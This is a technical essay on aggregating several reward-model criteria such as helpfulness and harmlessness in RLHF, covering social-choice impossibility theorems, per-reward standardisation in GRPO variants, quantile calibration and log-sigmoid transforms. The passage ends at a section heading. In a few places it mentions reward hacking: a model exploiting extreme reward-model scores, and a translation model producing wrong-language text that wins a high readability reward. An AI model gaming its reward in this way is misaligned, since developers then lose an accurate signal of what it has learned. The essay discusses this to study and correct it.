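Arrow's theorem assumes that the gaps between scores mean nothing. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that one criterion still decides every conflict when gaps do have meaning within each criterion, so that the rule's ranking only has to stay the same after a separate positive affine transform of each criterion's scores. Blackorby and Bossert explain that comparing two responses involves only two numbers per criterion, and a straight line can pass through any two points. For example, cubing turns scores of 1 and 3 into 1 and 27, but so does multiplying by 13 and subtracting 12. A rule whose ranking stays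 the same under every positive affine transform must therefore give the same ranking after cubing too. Knowing that one harmlessness gap is twice another would help only if the ranking of two responses could depend on a third, which the premises don't allow.

### The weakest-criterion rule needs comparable levels

Suppose a score of 2 means the same level of quality on every criterion, but only the order of levels has meaning. Any transform must then apply to all the scores alike, so responses can be ranked by their lowest score, a rule known as maximin.

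Response A scores (2, 1) and response B scores (1.6, 1.6), where the second score is harmlessness. Maximin ranks B higher. Cubing all four scores preserves that ranking, because B's lowest score becomes about 4.1 while A's stays at 1. The unweighted sum favours B by 3.2 to 3 before cubing, but A by 9 to 8.2 after. Doubling only the harmlessness scores reverses the maximin ranking, because A's lowest score becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.6.

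Blackorby and Bossert state which other rules pass this test if the criteria are interchangeable, so that (2, 1) and (1, 2) tie, and small changes in scores don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking. The only such rules sort each option's scores and rank by the one in a fixed position, such as the lowest, the second lowest or the highest. With two criteria, this means ranking by either the lower score or the higher one.

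A drawback of maximin is that it treats (9, 1) and (2, 1) as equally good. A variant called leximin compares the next-lowest scores when the lowest are equal, but a tiny change in a score can reverse its ranking.

### The weighted sum needs comparable gaps

If gaps are comparable across criteria but levels are not, the ranking must stay the same when a different constant is added to each criterion's scores and all scores are multiplied by one common factor. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that, if small changes in scores also can't cause sudden jumps in the ranking, the rule must be a weighted sum with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. Without that condition, an option with a higher weighted sum still ranks higher, but the theorem no longer determines how to rank options with equal sums.

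If the criteria are interchangeable, the weights must be equal. This result comes from a 1977 paper by the same two economists, and the core of its proof comes from the mathematician John Milnor. For example, suppose two responses score (3, 1) and (2, 2) on helpfulness and harmlessness. Because the criteria are interchangeable, (3, 1) can become (1, 3) without affecting the ranking. Subtracting 1 from both helpfulness scores and 2 from both harmlessness scores then leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which tie because they are reorderings of each other, so the original responses tie too. If one response has a higher sum, lowering all its scores equally until the sums match produces a tie, so it must have ranked higher before its scores were lowered.

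Equal weights come entirely from treating the criteria as interchangeable. A designer who rejects that premise can choose any other weights, and the theorem does not determine which.

### The product rule needs a true zero

In the last case, each score is positive and has a true zero but its own arbitrary unit. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Tsui and Weymark, 1997) shows that a rule without sudden jumps must rank responses by a product of powers, h^a · s^b, where a and b are not negative. Doubling every harmlessness score s multiplies every product by 2^b, so the ranking stays the same.

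Taking logarithms turns the product rule h^a · s^b into a weighted sum, a·log h + b·log s. Doubling s adds the same constant to log s for every response. The exponents, which the designer still has to choose, therefore act as weights on percentage changes. If a and b are both 1, doubling helpfulness makes up for halving harmlessness.

Moving a scale's zero point can reverse the ranking. With both exponents at 1, the rule multiplies the two scores, so (1.5, 2.4) beats (3, 1) by 3.6 to 3. If we add 1 to both harmlessness scores, the second in each pair, the first pair loses by 5.1 to 6. Weymark and Tsui also find that if scores can be negative as well as positive, the only rules left let one criterion decide everything.

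### Where Bradley-Terry scores belong

Separate comparisons determine each reward model's scores for a given prompt only up to an added constant. Maximin and the product rule are therefore unsuitable for raw Bradley-Terry scores, because adding a constant to one model's scores can change the rankings they produce. Such constants don't change the ranking from a weighted sum, but a weighted sum requires score differences to be comparable across models.

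The Bradley-Terry unit reflects only how consistently annotators choose. A designer could decide that equally consistent choices indicate equally important differences, and add the scores with equal weights, but comparisons made separately for each criterion provide no evidence for that judgment. Without it, the two units can't be compared, and Sen's theorem leaves only rules in which one criterion decides every conflict. If retraining could also compress part of a scale, Arrow's theorem applies, with the same result.

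Economists have the same difficulty when combining people's preferences. *Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) quotes a 2008 text in which Myles says that theorems deriving utilities from preferences justify only ordinal and cardinal utilities that can't be compared between people.

Exponentiating the scores doesn't remove the dependence on scale. It makes the scores positive and turns the arbitrary additive constant into an arbitrary factor, so the product rule can be used. But the product of exp(h)^a and exp(s)^b is exp(a·h + b·s), which ranks responses exactly as the weighted sum does. Doubling the original harmlessness score squares its exponential, which can change the product rule's ranking.

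### How far criteria resemble persons

A designer can read two responses and decide whether a gain in helpfulness is worth the added risk, whereas nobody can experience two people's welfare and compare them directly. The impossibility results therefore apply to rules that use only separate comparisons on each criterion, and a designer can also use judgments about tradeoffs between criteria.

Fairness also matters less when combining criteria than when combining people's preferences. A rule that always follows one person's preferences wrongs everybody else, but giving harmlessness priority over helpfulness need not wrong anyone. The objection to letting harmlessness decide every conflict is practical, since usefulness would count for nothing whenever one response scored even slightly higher on harmlessness than another. Criteria also have no claim to equal weight, so interchangeability is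 hard to justify for helpfulness and harmlessness, though it is plausible for people.

Real scores also cover only some of the possible combinations. In the three conflicts from *Safe RLHF*'s reward models, a wide range of weights gave sensible results. If most real conflicts are this lopsided, a weighted sum may work well enough even though it fails under arbitrary rescaling.

A rule that uses only the order of the scores can work under some restrictions on the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1948 result by Duncan Black for options that lie along a line. Suppose that responses run from cautious to permissive, and that each of three criteria gives its highest score at one point on that line, with scores falling on both sides. Ranking each pair of responses by the majority of criteria then never produces a cycle, and the winner is the response at the middle of the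 three peaks. Written responses differ in too many ways for this to hold generally.

However, the impossibility results can hold even when each person's ranking is fixed. D'Aspremont and Gevers discuss models in which only the numbers representing each ranking vary. If the options are varied enough, this can provide all the combinations of scores that the proofs need. Retraining a reward model can likewise change its scores without changing how it ranks the options.

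### Rules that no single reward can express

Even with comparable scores, a developer may be unable to express the chosen rule as an ordinary reinforcement learning reward function, which assigns one number to each action in each situation. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study rules that rank whole policies by their expected total reward on each criterion. They prove that if a single reward function ranks all policies the same way as such a rule, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

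This excludes most cases of four familiar rules:

- The lexicographic rule works only if a single reward already settles the ranking, for example because the others are equivalent or exactly opposed to it.
- The weakest-criterion rule works only if the same criterion is lowest for every policy.
- Counting how many criteria reach their thresholds works only if no policy's choice can affect whether a threshold is met.
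- Maximising one reward once another reaches a threshold works only if the two rewards are equivalent, or the threshold makes no difference to which reward counts.

Some combination rules rank policies in an order that no single reward's average can reproduce. Suppose policy P always refuses and averages 0 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness, while policy Q always complies and averages 2 and 0. A policy that tosses a coin between them for each prompt averages 1 on both. The weakest-criterion rule, which values a policy by its lower average, gives P and Q a value of 0 and the mixture a value of 1. A rule that requires an average harmlessness of at least 1 and then maximises helpfulness also ranks the mixture first. But under any single reward, the mixture's average is midway between those of P and Q, so it can't be higher than both.

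The lexicographic rule fails for another reason. Suppose the rule puts harmlessness first, and policy Z averages 0 on both criteria. It then ranks Q above Z, but mixing even a tiny share of P into Z moves the mixture above Q. A single reward that ranks Q above Z would still rank the mixture below Q if the share of P were small enough.

A developer can still reward each response with its lowest score, but this is a different objective. Every response from P or Q has a lowest score of 0, so the coin-tossing policy also averages 0. This reward requires every response to do well on both criteria, whereas the minimum of the averages lets a refusal on one prompt offset a harmful answer on another.

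Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly because training rarely finds the best policy. If the aim were only to make one particular policy optimal, some reward function would always work, provided the policy always makes the same choice in the same situation. Their setting also has no KL penalty. The result restricts reward functions but not training in general, since algorithms that track each criterion's average separately can pursue lexicographic and threshold goals.

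### Three ways to escape the impossibility results

A designer who doesn't want one criterion to decide every conflict can supply the missing exchange rate between criteria, for example from overall comparisons. D'Aspremont and Gevers place this step before their theory, in a stage where an observer chooses comparable scales. They admit that the theory can hardly help two observers who disagree about those scales.

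Another option is to give each criterion a reference level, such as the boundary between safe and unsafe. If zero marks this level on every score, a designer can rank responses by how many of their scores fall below zero, and break ties by one criterion chosen in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a head-count rule. The ranking doesn't change under a separate monotone transform of each score, as long as zero stays in place, but except in breaking ties, it doesn't depend on how far a score is from zero. The log-sigmoid transform also uses a reference level, but takes this distance into account.

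The designer can also let the ranking of two responses depend on other responses, for instance by adding up each response's ranks across all criteria. This sum does not change under any monotone transform of any score, but the result now depends on which other responses are included. In the encyclopedia's example with 15 voters and four options, the winner changes when one voter moves the other two options between the two leaders, even though no voter changes which leader they prefer.

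## Taking the scale from the model's own responses

Two common ways of rescaling reward models' scores compare each response with a sample of responses to the same prompt, much as adding up ranks compares responses with each other. Standardising converts a score into the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the sample's average. Quantile calibration converts it into the share of the sample that scores no higher. With either method, the developer can add the results across criteria without knowing the original units.

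### Standardising removes the unit and the zero

To standardise a score r, subtract the sample's mean m and divide by its standard deviation s. If someone multiplies every score by a positive number a and adds b, the mean becomes a·m + b and the standard deviation becomes a·s. The standardised score is then

(a·r + b − a·m − b) / (a·s) = (r − m) / s

which is the same as before. Standardising therefore cancels any positive affine transform, such as doubling the harmlessness scores. It doesn't cancel other transforms. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 standardise to −1.22, 0 and 1.22, but their cubes standardise to −1.00, −0.36 and 1.37.

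GRPO already standardises rewards within each prompt's group of responses. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response. With several rewards, developers usually add them first and standardise the total. This divides every criterion by the same number, so it doesn't change how much each criterion counts relative to the others.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculate how much each reward influences the advantage under this procedure. In a very large group, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

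(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ · σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the reward's standard deviation, σ is that of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of the reward's covariances with the other rewards. For uncorrelated rewards, this simplifies to σᵢ/σ. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has one of about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The model is then trained almost entirely on the second reward.

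Ichihara and colleagues' method, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward within the group before adding them. If the K rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 when there are two. They also prove that applying a separate positive affine transform to each reward never changes the order of the advantages under MO-GRPO, but can under GRPO.

### Evidence from translation, tool calls and mathematics

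Ichihara and colleagues trained three small language models to translate English into Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation accuracy, and jReadability, which measures how easy a Japanese text is to read. The table lists, in order, accuracy, readability, and how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translation to the original model's.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | MO-GRPO | Win rate, GRPO | Win rate, MO-GRPO |
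|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.66, 0.70 | 0.62, 0.86 | 0.69, 0.76 | 66.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen | 0.67, 0.66 | 0.65, 0.74 | 0.67, 0.67 | 53.0% | 88.8% |
| Llama | 0.65, 0.67 | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.66, 0.69 | 35.6% | 68.8% |

Plain GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models. Llama sometimes stopped writing Japanese, and one of its English paraphrases scored 0.99 for readability. MO-GRPO raised readability less, but it didn't lower accuracy in any model.

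Part of the problem was that text in the wrong language could earn a high readability score. In a similar test with Chinese, 68.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese after GRPO, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO. With a large penalty for such outputs, the shares fell to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, and the win rates were close, at 71.5% and 74.0%. Standardising limited the damage from a faulty reward, but correcting the reward removed most of the difference between the methods.

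Ichihara and colleagues also tried standardising with a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated once from older translation data. This too prevented the loss of accuracy, and it performed only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. Having a reasonable scale therefore seems to matter more than recomputing it for each group.

Balancing the rewards' influence can also leave a model's scores almost unchanged. In a test of general instruction following, one reward favoured long answers and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. MO-GRPO moved Qwen's score on the first from 5.55 to 5.51 and on the second from 0.42 to 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter and conflict. A developer willing to give up some control over length for better answers might prefer GRPO's scores of 5.81 and 0.36.

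In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) arrived at the same remedy while studying a different problem. Suppose a group contains two responses, each scored on two pass-or-fail tests. One response fails both tests, and the other passes either one or both. GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in either case, although a response that passes both tests should be reinforced more strongly. GDPO standardises each reward before adding them, so when the second response passes both tests, the sums are −1.41 and 1.41. It then standardises the sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

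Standardising each reward separately can still erase differences between responses. Suppose three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. The second reward is one minus the first, so with equal weights the standardised scores cancel and the advantages are all zero, although Liu and colleagues say they would be nonzero.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to continuous rewards for image captions. Ye and colleagues prove that when GRPO adds the rewards before standardising them, two captions with the same total get the same advantage, even if their individual rewards differ. This is a defect only if the developer did not intend one point of each reward to count equally. Standardising each reward separately still reduces each caption's rewards to one number, so it treats other pairs of captions as equal instead. Ye and colleagues report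 that separate standardising outperformed plain GRPO on their captioning rewards.

In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, the model had to choose a software function and fill in its arguments. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, while the format reward was 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO improved on GRPO by 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in formatting. A version of GRPO that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation never learned the format.

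The mathematics experiment rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 29.4% accuracy when trained with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The share of responses over the length limit was 6.5% with GDPO and 10.8% with GRPO. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses in all 15 comparisons, but its accuracy was higher in only ten, lower in four and tied in one.

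### When the scores are correlated

Standardising gives each score the same spread but doesn't account for overlap between scores. If two of three rewards measure nearly the same thing, the sum of all three counts it twice. Two methods from 2026 adjust for correlation in different ways.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) changes only the number by which GRPO divides. The variance of a total is the sum of the covariances between its components, including each component's own variance, so rewards on large scales dominate it. In the paper's example with three rewards, the third accounts for 91% of the sum, even though the strong correlation is between the first two. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation, which has no unit, and divides by the square root of the sum of these correlations.

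Even with the correction, the weighted total stays in raw units, so doubling the harmlessness scores still doubles their weight relative to helpfulness. The correction changes how strongly the model learns from one group of responses compared with another. It also removes GRPO's protection against changes in the overall reward scale, so doubling all the rewards now doubles every advantage.

CorrGRPO nevertheless did well when the weights were already sensible. The researchers trained coding models on seven rewards, each between 0 and 1, with a weight of 0.60 on passing all the tests and 0.05 on following the format. Across four model sizes, CorrGRPO's average pass rate on four benchmarks was 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points higher than GRPO's. GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO at the three smaller sizes and 1.6 points ahead at the largest. There may have been little mismatch in scale for GDPO's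 separate standardising to correct. On tool calling, CorrGRPO beat GRPO by 2.7 points for both a 7-billion- and a 4-billion-parameter model.

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, adjust the sum itself. They standardise each reward, then apply whitening, a linear transformation that makes the components uncorrelated while keeping each as close as possible to its original reward. The developer's weights apply to these components. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the weights mean. If a weight expresses how much the reward itself matters, correlation needs no correction, as Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge.

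Whitening can even train the model to do worse on a reward. If two rewards have weights a and b, where a is larger, the effective weight on the second becomes negative when the correlation between the rewards exceeds 2ab / (a² + b²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. A mathematics experiment used those weights for accuracy and format, respectively. The correlation started at about 0.98 because only correct answers could receive the format reward. During training, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, while accuracy kept rising.

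On tool calling with three rewards, whitening gave a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven runs, by 3.8% on average. Accuracy on new prompts was 0.438 with whitening and 0.446 with GDPO, which was not a statistically significant difference. With four rewards, whitening's accuracy was about 0.03 lower in the two runs the researchers checked. They also switched from standardising within each prompt to standardising across the batch, so it is unclear which change raised the training reward. They do not recommend the method for improving accuracy on new prompts.

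### Quantile calibration removes every monotone transform

Standardising fixes the mean and spread of a score but leaves the shape of its scale alone. Quantile calibration also removes the shape. For a response y to prompt x, it computes

q(y) = the probability that r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y)

where y′ is a fresh response from the reference policy. If m is any strictly increasing function, m(r(x, y′)) ≤ m(r(x, y)) holds exactly when r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y). The same reference responses therefore count, and q(y) does not change.

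If scores are continuous, the calibrated scores of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To see why, let t be the raw score such that a share u of reference responses score t or lower. A reference response has a calibrated score q ≤ u exactly when its raw score is at most t, which happens with probability u. Helpfulness and harmlessness scores for these responses therefore have the same distribution after calibration, even if their raw distributions were very different.

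In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced this as a separate step before reinforcement learning. They wanted to train a model for later use with best-of-k sampling. For each training prompt, they drew 100 responses from the reference policy and ranked new responses against them, counting a tie as half a win. Their error bound implies that with 100 samples, every estimated quantile is within about 0.14 of its true value with 95% probability. Reducing this margin to 0.05 would take about 740 samples per prompt.

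Balashankar and colleagues also compared scores with ranks for ten prompts and found that the relationship differed from prompt to prompt, so a single correction for the whole reward model would not have been enough. Training on calibrated scores gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than earlier methods for helpfulness and harmlessness, and about the same trade-off for summarisation. They trained for each criterion separately, so these results do not show how well a sum of calibrated scores works.

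Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the even distribution for another purpose. The constant Z(x) in the formula for the optimal policy is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. For raw scores it is very hard to estimate, because a few rare high scores dominate the average. They calculate that with normally distributed scores and β at 0.1, a reasonable estimate would need about 10⁴⁰ samples. For a quantile, the average is just the integral of exp(u/β) from 0 to 1:

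Z = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

This is the same for every prompt. Knowing it lets developers train on single scored responses instead of pairs. On a set of coding problems, the resulting model passed 32.7% of test cases on average, compared with 30.2% for a model trained with direct preference optimisation. The formula would not apply directly to a sum of two quantiles, because the sum's distribution depends on how the criteria are correlated.

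Scores with few possible values need more care, because the treatment of ties affects how much they count when added to other rewards. Suppose a test is pass or fail and one reference response in ten passes. If ties count as full wins, as in Matrenok and colleagues' definition, a pass gets 1 and a failure gets 0.9, a gap of 0.1. If ties count half, the values are 0.95 and 0.45, and the gap is 0.5 whatever the pass rate.

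### What it means to add quantiles or their logarithms

A response's quantile on helpfulness is the probability that it scores at least as high as a random response from the reference policy. The average quantile of a trained model's responses is the model's win rate against the reference policy on helpfulness. Training on the sum of two quantiles therefore maximises the sum of two win rates, minus the KL penalty.

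This is the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. The criteria are the voters, and the reference policy's responses are the options. A response that scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness gets the same sum as one that scores 0.5 on both.

Adding logarithms gives a different ranking:

log q_h + log q_s = log(q_h · q_s)

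The product is the probability that the response does at least as well as a random reference response on helpfulness and at least as well as a second, independently drawn one on harmlessness. It is 0.25 for the balanced response and 0.09 for the other. Because both factors are probabilities, the product can express "good on both criteria" without a unit for either.

Using a separate draw for each criterion affects the result. Suppose the more helpful reference responses are always less harmless. A response at the median on both criteria would still have a product of 0.25, but it would not beat any single reference response on both.

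Under training on the logarithms, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by (q_h · q_s) raised to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, this is like drawing a response from the reference policy and keeping it only if it scores at least as high as each of ten fresh draws on helpfulness and each of ten more on harmlessness. With one criterion, it is the same as best-of-11 sampling. A developer who cares more about harmlessness can give it more weight, which means comparing the response with more draws on that criterion.

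A response that scores below all 100 sampled ones has an estimated quantile of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. The developer therefore has to set a minimum value, and that choice determines how heavily the worst responses are penalized.

### A third response can change the order of two others

With either transform, as with summed ranks, the order of two responses depends on the other responses in the sample. Suppose response P scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and Q scores 0 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness. The developer standardises their scores in a group with one other response.

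| Third response | Sum for P | Sum for Q | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 10) | 0.41 | −1.82 | P |
| (10, 0.5) | −1.82 | 0.41 | Q |

In the first group, the third response's score of 10 widens the spread of the harmlessness scores, so Q's one-point lead on harmlessness is worth only 0.22 standard deviations, while P's one-point lead on helpfulness is worth 2.45. In the second group, the helpfulness scores have the wider spread, so Q's lead is worth more than P's, even though P and Q are unchanged.

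Ranking responses within the group gives the same reversal. In the first group, the third response falls between P and Q on helpfulness but above both on harmlessness, so P leads Q by two places on helpfulness and trails by one on harmlessness. When quantiles are summed, the trade-off between criteria for any two responses depends on how many other responses lie between them on each criterion.

A larger sample makes accidents like this rarer. Adding one response to a sample of 100 changes a quantile by at most about 0.01, but a single extreme score can still change a standard deviation greatly. Even a perfect estimate depends on the policy that generated the responses, so two developers with identical reward models and different reference policies could rank P and Q differently. In GRPO, the groups come from the model being trained, so the exchange rate also changes as the model improves.

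### Equal spread is not equal importance

Dividing by the standard deviation makes a typical difference in helpfulness count as much as a typical difference in harmlessness. People's priorities don't justify this equal weighting. With a pass-or-fail safety check, each failure also counts for less when the model fails more often. Failing lowers the score by 4.1 standard deviations if one response in 16 fails, but by only 2 if half of them fail.

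A developer can put weights on the standardised scores, as Ichihara and colleagues suggest for cases such as safety and style. These weights keep their meaning if retraining changes a reward model's scale linearly, but they may not produce the intended priorities. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on response length from 1 to 0.5, the share of overlong answers barely changed, because brevity was much easier to learn than correctness. The share rose clearly only when they lowered the weight to 0.25. They got more predictable results by granting the length reward only to correct answers.

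### A nearly constant score has its noise amplified

Suppose four answers to a cooking question score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on helpfulness and 5.03, 5.02, 5.01 and 5.00 on harmlessness. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 95% of annotators would find the last answer more helpful than the first, but they would be almost evenly split on which is more harmless. If each criterion's scores are standardised within the group and then added, every answer totals zero, and the model being trained learns nothing from the group. Replacing the scores with ranks within the group has the same effect.

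Olaleye and colleagues suspect that this happened in their tool-calling experiment. When all four responses in a group passed the accuracy check, their length rewards could range only from 0.61 to about 0.76, but GDPO scaled those differences up to the size it gives larger ones. They offer this as one of three possible explanations for GDPO's lower training reward, but did not test it separately.

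The usual fix is to compute the standard deviation across a batch of many prompts, so that tiny differences on one prompt stay tiny. Unlike standardising within each prompt, this does not correct for a scale that differs between, say, medical and general prompts. Batch statistics also did not help in Olaleye and colleagues' one direct test, which used two rewards and three runs. The training reward was 0.965, compared with 0.986 for GDPO.

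### Quantiles discard the size of gaps

Suppose 99 of 100 reference responses are harmless and score between 4 and 5 on harmlessness, and the last one explains how to make a poison and scores −20. Its quantile is 0.01, and the next-worst response's is 0.02. A sum of quantiles would rank the poison recipe above the next-worst response if its helpfulness quantile were more than 0.01 higher. With a sum of log quantiles, the recipe's helpfulness quantile would have to be more than twice as high, because its harmlessness quantile is half as large. But that requirement would be the same if the recipe's harmlessness score were only slightly below the next-worst score.

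One defence of using quantiles is that the gap between raw scores may be unreliable, because extreme scores are often errors that a language model can learn to exploit. A quantile limits the gain from exploiting them, since it cannot exceed 1. This limit becomes a drawback once the trained model beats nearly every reference response, because further improvements then barely raise its score.

The developer can also reshape the scale after calibration. Balashankar and colleagues did this for harmlessness, where an attacker might sample several responses and use the worst. They trained on −exp(−10q), which makes differences near the bottom of the scale matter far more than those near the top. The worst of four responses then beat the reference policy's worst up to 5% more often than with the best earlier method. The transformed score still depends only on rank, so if every reference response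 to a prompt is safe, it penalises the lowest-ranked one as heavily as if it were dangerous.

The same limitation affects any exchange rate based on relative position. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) use quantiles to decide whether a better response is worth a longer wait, so that one setting works across prompts and reward models. They note that when raw scores are already comparable across prompts, as with the accuracy of mathematical answers, calibrating them this way changes the goal from being right more often to doing better than the model's usual answer to each prompt.

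## Adding log-sigmoid scores to express "good on every criterion"

The log-sigmoid transform also compares each response with other responses to the same prompt. Unlike a quantile, it preserves how far a response falls short, so a very bad response scores far below a slightly weak one. Wang and colleagues derived it by stating what the trained model should do and then working out which reward would produce that behavior.

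### From a goal to a reward

Let G be the event that an annotator judges response y to prompt x good. Wang and colleagues want the trained model to sample from the reference policy's responses, conditional on G. By Bayes' rule, that means multiplying each response's original probability by its chance of being good:

π_target(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(G | x, y)

A developer could sample from this distribution without training by drawing responses from the reference policy, showing each to a random annotator, and keeping only those the annotator approves. If two responses start out equally likely, and annotators approve the first 80% of the time and the second 40%, the first ends up twice as common.

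Wang and colleagues control the strength of this effect by raising P(G | x, y) to the power 1/β. Setting β to 0.5 squares the probability, as if two annotators in a row had to approve, and the first response becomes four times as common.

The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same form, with exp(u/β) in place of the power of P(G | x, y), where u is the reward used in training. The two distributions coincide if

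u(x, y) = log P(G | x, y)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, had already interpreted the optimum as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Wang and colleagues start from the posterior they want and solve for the reward.

It remains to estimate P(G | x, y). If annotators had labelled single responses as good or bad, a model trained on those labels would output the log-odds of "good", and the sigmoid would turn them into a probability. Comparisons give meaning only to differences between scores. Wang and colleagues therefore call a response good if annotators prefer it to a particular reference response, whose score is r_ref(x). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that is σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), so the reward is

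u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

### Why each score must be centred

Suppose two responses score 0 and 2, and the reference response scores 0. After the transform, the two differ by 0.57, which multiplies the odds of the better one by 1.8 when β is 1. Now suppose a retrained reward model adds 5 to every score for this prompt, which doesn't affect any comparison between responses. Without centring, the developer would compare log σ(5) with log σ(7), which differ by only 0.006, and training would hardly distinguish the responses. If the retrained model subtracted 5 instead, the difference would be 1.96, which would multiply the odds by about 7.

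Subtracting the reference score removes each prompt's offset, because the offset shifts the reference score by the same amount. With several criteria, leaving the offsets in would also change how much each criterion counts from one prompt to the next. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested several sigmoid-like functions without the logarithm, and the centred versions consistently won more comparisons than the uncentred ones.

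### From one criterion to several

For a model that should be both helpful and harmless, Wang and colleagues condition on the response being good on both criteria. Each reward model gives the probability for its own criterion. If the two judgements are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, the probability that both are favourable is the product, and its logarithm is a sum:

u(x, y) = log σ(h − h_ref) + log σ(s − s_ref)

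Here h and s are the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and each criterion can have its own reference response. The same step works for any number of criteria.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference from a raw sum with two responses:

| | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating the reference on criterion A | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Chance of beating the reference on criterion B | 0.90 | 0.99 |
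| Sum of centred raw scores | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 |
| Chance of being good on both | 0.81 | 0.446 |

The raw sums tie because adding log-odds multiplies the odds, and 9 × 9 equals 9/11 × 99. Training on the raw sum therefore leaves the relative odds of the two responses unchanged. Training on the transformed sum multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by 0.81/0.446, or about 1.8, when β is 1, and by nearly 400 when β is 0.1.

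### The exchange rate depends on both scores

The slope of log σ(z) at a centred score z is 1 − σ(z), the probability that the response loses to the reference. This slope is 0.993 five points below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and 0.007 five points above it, so the transform is almost a straight line for poor responses and almost flat for very good ones.

Write p_h and p_s for the chances of beating the helpfulness and harmlessness references. A small gain in harmlessness is then worth (1 − p_s) / (1 − p_h) times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness:

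| p_h | p_s | Helpfulness points worth one harmlessness point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.018 |
| 0.99 | 0.45 | 55 |

If a response is far below both references, the rate is close to 1 and the rule behaves like an unweighted sum. If it is far above both, the result depends mostly on the lower score, much as in the weakest-criterion rule. For example, if a response is 3 points above one reference and 6 above the other, a point on the lower score counts about 19 times as much as a point on the higher one.

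The transform also limits the gain from raising an already high score. When β is 1, a response with a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness can gain at most a factor of 1/0.9, or 1.11, from further improvement. Losses have no such limit. With a harmlessness reference of 4.5, a poison recipe's score of −20 is transformed to −24.5, while another response's score of 4 is transformed to −0.97. Log quantiles would separate the two by only 0.7 if they were the worst of 100 responses.

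### What the derivation assumes

The claim that the sum expresses "good on every criterion" depends on four premises:

- Annotators' choices on each criterion follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- A response is good on a criterion if annotators prefer it to one reference response.
- For a given prompt and response, the judgement on one criterion is independent of the judgements on the others.
- The goal is to condition the reference policy on goodness, not to maximise something.

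### Errors in the Bradley-Terry model matter most for poor responses

The derivation needs the Bradley-Terry model only to turn scores into probabilities. The model assumes that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If annotators prefer one response to a second 90% of the time, and the second to the reference 90% of the time, the model predicts that they will prefer the first to the reference with odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8% of the time. Suppose the true figure is 95%, because some annotators click carelessly. The error raises the response's weight in the target distribution by only 4%. But for a response equally far below the reference, the model predicts a 1.2% chance of winning when the true chance is 5%, so training gives the response about a quarter of the weight it should have.

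In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) examine the extreme case where annotators always prefer one response to another. The Bradley-Terry model then requires an infinite gap between the two scores, and the trained model never produces the losing response, however strong the KL penalty. With few comparisons, the annotations can be unanimous by chance even if the true preference is only 80%. They note that in practice reward models tend to underfit such data, which keeps the scores finite.

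With the log-sigmoid transform, a response that always beats the reference gets a reward of zero instead of infinity, but one that always loses still gets minus infinity.

### Beating a reference is not the same as being good

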